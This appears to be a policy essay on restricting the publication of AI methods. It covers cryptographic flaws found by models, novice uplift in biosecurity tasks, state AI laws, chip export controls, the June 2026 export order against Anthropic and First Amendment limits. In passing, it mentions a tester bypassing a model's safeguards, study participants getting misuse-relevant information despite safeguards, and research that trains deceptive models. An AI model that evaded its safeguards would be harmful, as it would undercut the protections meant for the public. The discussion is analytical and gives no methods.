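Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, with code that demonstrated it. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, according to DoNews' *Claude发现HAWK后量子签名漏洞致其退出NIST标准*.

Every factor on the defenders' side of the framework was favourable. Nobody was using HAWK, so attackers had no systems to target. A single team could solve the problem by withdrawing HAWK, and NIST had other candidates. Publication also let independent cryptographers check the result, and may have prevented the adoption of a weak standard. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from publishing the details, since Anthropic had warned the designers privately at least a month earlier. They might have withdrawn HAWK after that warning alone, though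 others would then have had to take the reason on trust.

Anthropic suggested at the time that researchers should think about what to do if a model found a weakness in a system already in use, and by December it had to decide this itself. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography the internet relies on. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. According to their joint statement, there was no immediate threat to the public.

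NIST had already approved replacements that the discoveries did not affect, so a fix existed here, but it would spread slowly. The two companies planned to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. On 15 March, Google's Chrome browser would stop trusting one older type of key used by the bodies that certify websites. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reports that the federal government had recently moved its own deadline forward from 2035, but only to 2030. Publishing the attack in December would have given it to criminals years before some users had protection.

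Even so, secrecy was imperfect. Defenders had to know something was wrong in order to hurry, and each public step gave outsiders a hint about where to look. After a week of rumours among cryptographers, Chrome's announcement named a type of key but gave no reason. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said nobody had shared the discovery with it, so at least one important defender was planning its response without the details.

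The two companies also found weaknesses independently within the same few months. It is not publicly known whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third laboratory could find them too, possibly before the slower users are protected.

A published method for making AI better at hacking would resemble the December case more than HAWK, because no single team could withdraw everything that the resulting models might attack. Defenders would have to repair many systems, some of them old and poorly maintained. A six-month head start would help the owners of a browser much more than a hospital with ageing equipment.

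### Expertise as a weakening barrier

Secrecy does most to stop people who could use a method but not discover it, and AI models seem to be increasing the number of such people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult problems relevant to biosecurity to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some could use several language models, while others had only the internet. Those with the models were about four times as accurate, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9 times. Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

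The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the researchers wanted the novices to have ample time. The participants also knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. More importantly, the study took place entirely on a computer and did not test whether novices could work in a laboratory. Getting a gene drive into an unfamiliar insect, for example, takes practical skill that a novice with a chatbot may still lack.

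Other details make the result more worrying. The models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, dated from 2025 and were well behind those available by the end of 2026. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so people who learned to use them better could have scored higher too. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the companies' safeguards.

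Zhang and colleagues did not study AI engineering, but a lack of practical skill may be a weaker barrier there. Models are trained entirely on computers, so a novice would need the hardware but not laboratory skills.

When expertise becomes easier to get, more people can use what others publish, which makes publication more dangerous, but more people can also make discoveries themselves, which makes secrecy less useful. In the earlier example of 100 groups, five could discover a method and 30 could use a published version, so 25 could use it only if it were published. If AI help raised the first two numbers to ten and 60, 50 groups would depend on publication. If it raised them to 50 and 60, only ten would, because most of the groups that could use the method could also discover it themselves.

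Unlike the novice study, which is about using knowledge, HAWK is evidence about discovering it. The person who guided Claude to the attack had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For now, such discoveries mostly require the best closed models. That restriction may not last long either, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the best available models within a year or less. If that pace continues, people outside the leading companies could soon have the kind of help those companies had when they made a discovery, and might then be able to find an unpublished method themselves.

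## Who could enforce a restriction on publishing AI methods?

At present, nobody could enforce a general restriction on publishing AI methods. Companies can keep their own methods secret, and the US government can limit who gets advanced chips. But the main AI laws in the United States and the European Union do not prohibit publishing methods, and an American law that did would probably conflict with the First Amendment. Most recent proposals to review AI research the way biologists review theirs would control what people do with AI systems without restricting what they publish.

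### Who holds each lever

Gene drive researchers answer to biosafety committees, funders and national regulators, and they have to work with living organisms. AI methods go through fewer checks, and different people control those checks.

| Lever | Who holds it | Whom it reaches | How people could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company secrecy | The developer's managers | Staff and business partners | Independent discovery, leaks or distillation |
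| Research funding | Governments and foundations | Researchers who depend on grants | Private money |
| Preprint servers | The organisations that run them | Authors who want to post there | Posting on another website |
| Conferences and journals | Organisers and editors | Authors who want the credit | Publishing elsewhere |
| Employment contracts | Employers, with help from the courts | Current and former staff | Using remembered knowledge in a new job |
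| Computing hardware | Chip makers, data centres and governments | Anyone who needs many advanced chips | Front companies, smuggling or more efficient methods |

Company secrecy is the strongest of these because it takes effect before an idea leaves the company, but it depends on the company wanting to keep the idea secret.

Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, can refuse papers, and they enforce some rules. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports that arXiv, the main server for AI research, has publicised sanctions because so many manuscripts contained citations that AI had invented. Moderators can easily check whether a cited paper exists, but judging whether a new training method is dangerous may take experts and costly experiments. Researchers can also post a refused paper on their own website the same day.

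Conference organisers would also struggle to enforce a restriction. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has used ethics reviewers since 2020, but they see a paper after the work is complete, as the journal editors did with bird flu. By then, AI researchers have often posted the paper publicly.

Employers can use contracts and trade secret law against staff who take documents to a rival, but they can't easily stop people from using what they remember. California, where many leading AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. If 50 people understand a method and a tenth of them change employers each year, five people a year take it to another company. These protections also belong to the employer, so a government could not use them to stop a company that wanted to publish.

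### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* explains that these are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that a developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents likely to kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. AGORA's *California SB 53*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists other duties, including transparency reports, and civil penalties for violations.

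None of these duties restricts what a developer may publish about its methods or requires it to publish them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The framework must cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. This partly addresses the worry that a company could hide a dangerous method and keep using it, although the company assesses those risks itself.

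Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The examples of such incidents in Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) include the theft of a model's weights, but only if it leads to death or injury. They don't include the theft or publication of a training method.

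A law that depends on the size of a training run is also poorly suited to methods that reduce the computing needed for training. If a new technique halved the computing needed to train a model that now takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, that model would fall below California's threshold. The law would not have applied to the researchers who invented the technique if they had never trained a frontier model.

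The legislature chose this narrow scope. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's sponsors responded to opponents' concerns by removing independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the computing threshold. These changes spare small companies and most universities, but they also leave the state with less outside evidence about whether large companies follow their own frameworks.

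New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, a requirement that California dropped. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An auditor could find that a company had handled a dangerous method carelessly, but neither law gives anyone the power to block a paper's publication.

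The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering methods. Companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe must keep technical documentation, including a description of how they trained each model, and show it to regulators on request. Regulators can therefore learn about methods that the public never sees. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had that month also gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and it contains no procedure for reviewing a paper before publication.

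### Controlling the chips

Governments can try to limit who can use a method even after it has been published. The November 2026 American rule on remote access to chips does this by restricting computing power. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import advanced American chips could rent them in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in this way.

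The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers might pass the chips on, with an exception for American companies there.

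Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips calculate. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of maximum speed, they would take about ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that California uses to define a frontier model. A company below the threshold could not train such a model in a useful time, but it could run many smaller experiments and might discover methods of its own.

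The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that work together as one system. A customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres, although splitting a large training run between them would be slow and difficult. The customer could also rent through a company whose ownership is hard to trace, so the rule requires suppliers to investigate their customers. Chips that online retailers and social media companies use to recommend products or posts don't count towards the threshold, so a dishonest customer could claim to be using its chips for that purpose.

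Chip controls make it harder to use a published method, but they have little effect on people who already own chips or who download a finished model. The controls also change with politics. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews applications to export certain chips.

The November rule also abolished the only American export control written specifically for model weights. The Biden administration had issued that control in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, and the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that it applied to closed-weight models. The government never enforced it, and it would not have applied to a paper explaining how to train a model.

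### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The government's most forceful intervention so far restricted access to finished models. An executive order had set up a voluntary review of new models before their release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says that Anthropic gave the government a preview and worked with it to reduce the risks. On 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

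Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew two models for everyone.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying the tester had found only a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

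The episode shows that the American government can stop a company from offering an AI model almost overnight. The government used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials had regularly sent such letters about chip sales to China, but that the breadth of this order was unprecedented. Such letters are a poor way to enforce publication policy, because other companies can't learn the rules from a secret letter and outsiders can't check whether the government is treating rivals equally.

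Lawyers also disagreed about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible, though he doubted that it covered every use of the models by foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if this reveals the technology itself. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or code. The government could cite the risk of distillation, but the essay compares this with the risk that a skilled programmer will reverse-engineer ordinary software. The regulations treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code as an export, but not giving them a working copy of the program.

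An unpublished training method might fit the regulations better than access to a chatbot does. They define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a confidential description of how to train a model could fit this definition. The government might therefore try to stop a company from sharing such a method with foreigners. Rozenshtein warned that controls on weights could exclude the foreign researchers needed to fix a model's problems, and controls on methods could do the same.

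### Legal limits on stopping a publication

Export controls are much weaker against a method that its inventor wants to publish. Harvard Law Review points out that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software, an exemption that reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. They also exempt published technology, which includes papers that anyone can read. A company could therefore face controls on whom it told about a secret method, but might face none if it published the method.

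A second exemption covers fundamental research in science, engineering and mathematics, if the researchers intend to publish their results and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. This makes it easier for academics to publish everything than to publish selectively. A university group that shared an AI method only with approved readers could lose the exemption, as the bird flu researchers did, and might need a licence before discussing the work with its own foreign students.

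Congress could change these exemptions, but it could not easily get around the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking publication rather than punishing it afterwards, though they have allowed it in rare cases. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the judge was right.

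The closest rulings for AI come from disputes about computer code in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to publish encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges found the licensing scheme unconstitutional, partly because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

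Courts have also recognised that code does things as well as expressing ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A government might use this reasoning to restrict model weights, which hardly anyone reads as a form of expression. It would find it much harder to restrict a paper that explains a method in words and equations, even though ideas are the hardest kind of information to take back.

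A funder can also make limits on publication a condition of a grant, as the 2026 policy on high-risk biology allows, and a company can promise a government customer that it will keep a method secret. Companies could also agree among themselves to withhold methods, though such an agreement between competitors might raise antitrust questions. These measures work only on people who want the money or choose to sign. The First Amendment does not bind other governments, but a paper published in one country is available in all the others.

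### Rival companies and rival states

People who hope that AI researchers will restrain themselves often cite the biologists who voluntarily paused some genetic engineering work in the 1970s. Scientists had just learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and nobody knew the risks. In February 1975, about 150 of the biologists met at Asilomar in California, with a few lawyers and journalists (Greenfieldboyce, 2025). Roy Curtiss, a biologist who attended, recalled that the scientists were "essentially evaluating their own work and its impact on society".

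Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the meeting's approach to self-regulation, which people now hold up as a model, is a larger part of its legacy than its specific rules. Conditions for self-regulation were unusually good. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and a scientist who waited risked losing credit for a discovery but not a business. The following year, NIH made the scientists' recommendations a requirement for its grants. The 2012 pause in bird flu research had similar advantages, since 39 researchers could announce it together.

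A company that stopped developing AI could lose customers, investors and staff to rivals that carried on. A government might worry that stopping would give an adversary a military advantage. Each might prefer that everyone stopped, yet refuse to stop alone.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, put a similar problem into a simple mathematical model. Their subject is whether universities and other institutions refuse to let the military use their AI research. Each institution chooses a level of restraint between 0 and 1. It gains some prestige from restraint but gives up money and influence, and it has more to gain from breaking ranks when its competitors hold back. With the paper's default values, an institution's best choice is

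*r* = (0.3 − 0.8*R*) / 1.2,

where *R* is the average restraint of its competitors. If the competitors show none, the institution chooses 0.25. If they show 0.375 or more, it chooses zero, because it can profit from their good behaviour. Everyone's choices are consistent only at 0.15, so voluntary restraint stays low.

The model uses illustrative values and leaves out the possibility that some AI companies race mainly because they fear their rivals. Those companies would be more willing to slow down if their rivals did too, so an agreement that reassured everyone could last. The model also can't show that enforcement would work, because it assumes that every institution obeys once somebody has a veto.

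Restricting publication creates different incentives from pausing research. The leading AI companies already keep most of their methods secret, so a rule against publishing would require little change from them and might protect them from newcomers. It would mainly constrain academics, whose careers depend on papers, and companies that attract users and staff by being open. Several of the most successful open-weight developers are Chinese, and an American rule would not stop them from publishing their discoveries.

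Breaches would at least be easier to notice than breaches of a pause, because a company can train a model in secret but can't secretly publish a paper. However, if one country in ten ignored a pause, there would still be less research than before, whereas a method withheld by nine countries would stop being secret as soon as the tenth published it.

### Proposals for biology-style review

In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Andreas Brenneis (2025) argued that research ethics committees should consider how people might misuse AI work, much as they review medical studies. Researchers could also use checklists and register their plans early, which resembles Esvelt's advance disclosure. Universities already have such committees, so this would be relatively easy to start. But a committee used to protecting patients may know little about training language models, and most of the leading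 methods come from companies that don't answer to a university.

Sahoo and colleagues propose a stronger check, in the form of committees with the power to veto a harmful use. They object that ethics statements often let institutions document a concern and then carry on. Civil rights advocates and people from affected communities would have as much say on the committees as technical experts. A veto would require a specific trigger, such as credible evidence of military use, surveillance of a marginalised group or a breach of international law, and researchers could appeal. Universities could write these powers into contracts, and funders could make them a condition of grants.

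The proposed vetoes would apply to "transfer and deployment (not inquiry or publication)", but elsewhere the paper suggests that institutions could delay publication while they assess risks, and that conferences and online repositories could enforce conditions on use. The veto triggers don't suit decisions about publication well. A committee can ask what a particular army plans to do with a system, but it would have to guess who might use a method that is published for everyone.

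For AI systems that carry out research themselves, Jimenez and colleagues recommend limiting access to dangerous capabilities, testing systems before deployment and coordinating internationally. Rozenshtein quotes a related proposal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made days before the order against his company. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism. Under both proposals, reviewers could measure what an existing system does, whereas someone reviewing a method would have to predict what other people could build with it.

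Predicting whether a method will enable harm is harder in AI than in biology. A committee can ask whether an experiment would make a virus spread more easily, and most experiments would not. But a better training method may improve a model's medical advice, programming and hacking all at once. Reviewers who restricted any method that could contribute to harm would block nearly every important advance, while requiring proof of a specific danger might lead them to block almost none.

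Even accurate reviewers would stop many harmless papers. Suppose a conference received 20,000 papers, 20 of which contained a dangerous method. If reviewers caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, they would stop 16 dangerous papers and about 400 harmless ones. They would also need time to read all 20,000 papers, and Jimenez and colleagues warn that human reviewers already can't keep up with manuscripts written by AI.

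Small groups would suffer most from these delays. A large company can employ people to handle a review and keep using its method while it waits, but a doctoral student may need the paper to get a job. Exempting small groups, as California does, would help them, but it would also exempt any small group that found a dangerous technique that needs few resources. It might be better to select papers for review by subject and let researchers publish after a fixed deadline, although a deadline short enough for a student might be too short for a proper assessment.

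Reviewers would need to take particular care with safety research, because much of it looks dangerous. Researchers train models to deceive to learn how to detect deception, and they look for ways around safeguards so that developers can fix them. If a reviewer blocked a paper describing a flaw, every developer except the one that found it could remain unaware that its own models had the same flaw. Sharing the findings confidentially with other developers would reduce this risk, provided that someone other than the largest companies decided who received them.
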